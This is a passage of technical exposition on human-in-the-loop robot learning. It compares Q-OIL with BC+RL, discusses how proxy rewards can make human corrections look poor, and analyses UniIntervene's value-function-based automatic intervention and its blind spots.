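For the two-armed tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained model on 25 demonstrations and then froze it. A second policy learned small adjustments to the model's movements. The comparison method, BC+RL, is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so the difference between their results should come from the bonus.

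| Task | Trials per method | BC+RL success | Q-OIL success | Human control in training, BC+RL | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result, 15 successes against none, is too large a gap to explain by luck in the test trials. Seven successes against three is much weaker evidence. If both policies were equally good and succeeded in ten of their 20 combined trials, a gap at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time. The trials also can't show how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

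### When the judge learned from a proxy

All these findings about human quality depend on $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which come from the task reward. If that reward is a proxy, a correct human can look suboptimal. With the speed-and-crash reward, for example, a driver who slowed down to open a gap behind a truck would appear to have made a poor correction.

The timing analysis has the same weakness. A tailgating car gets its full reward for speed, so its measured progress looks normal when the driver takes over. The takeover would then seem to have no cause or be counted as noise.

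The simulated tasks had a reliable test of success, so this problem is less serious there. But the reward still covered only success and, through the discount, speed. A participant who moved slowly to avoid knocking something over would score worse than one who rushed. Some of the gap between corrections and the reference policy may reflect such caution. The researchers could have checked this by asking participants why they intervened, or by having independent judges rate the recordings.

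Q-OIL's bonus raises the value of a correction by at most $b$, so it can reverse the task critic's ranking of two actions only when their values differ by less than $b$. In the earlier two-action example, the proxy assigned 1.0 to closing in and 0.6 to easing off. A bonus of 0.1 raises easing off to 0.7, so the car still closes in unless the imitation term prevents it.

Separating the critics keeps the bonus from affecting earlier decisions, but the task critic still propagates the proxy's errors back to them. Q-OIL is therefore a method for learning from an imperfect person when the reward is correct, and all its experiments test that situation.

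### UniIntervene: a value function in place of the person

If people mostly intervene when progress stalls, a program that measures progress could intervene for them. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built one for real robot arms. They trained a value function on recordings of successes and failures. Its target rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful recording and stays at 0 in a failed one. Further loss terms tie the values to the success reward and discourage overestimates.

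The program computes a risk score from the last eight changes in value, $\Delta V$:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Suppose the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps. Each step falls short by 0.005, and the score is 0.7 × 0.0285 ≈ 0.02. If the value had risen by 0.01 per step to reach 0.3, the score would be −0.02. The program takes over when its prediction of this score is zero or higher, roughly when recent progress has averaged less than 0.005 per step. It then searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation and retrieves a high-value state that followed it. Another policy, trained by imitation, steers the robot towards that state. A person can still take over if this fails.

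Robots trained with UniIntervene succeeded in 88 percent of trials across five tasks, compared with 81 percent for HIL-SERL alone. With 20 trials per task, the difference could be due to chance. The reduction in human work is clearer, with people controlling 14.6 percent of training steps instead of 34.3 percent.

However, the program's corrections are no longer independent of the reward. The program uses the same value function, learned from recorded successes, to decide when the robot needs help and which states are worth returning to. Suppose the recordings count a memory module as inserted when it is only resting in its slot. The value then rises as the robot approaches that position, so the program does not intervene. It may also store the position as a recovery target and steer other attempts towards it. A person watching might notice that the module is loose.

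Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value function can trigger recovery too early or too late. If the reward is biased, the value function may also never trigger recovery where a person would have stepped in. Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis that the two signals are wrong in different states cannot hold for corrections derived from the reward. Only the remaining human takeovers can provide information missing from the reward, and the program is designed to make those takeovers rare.
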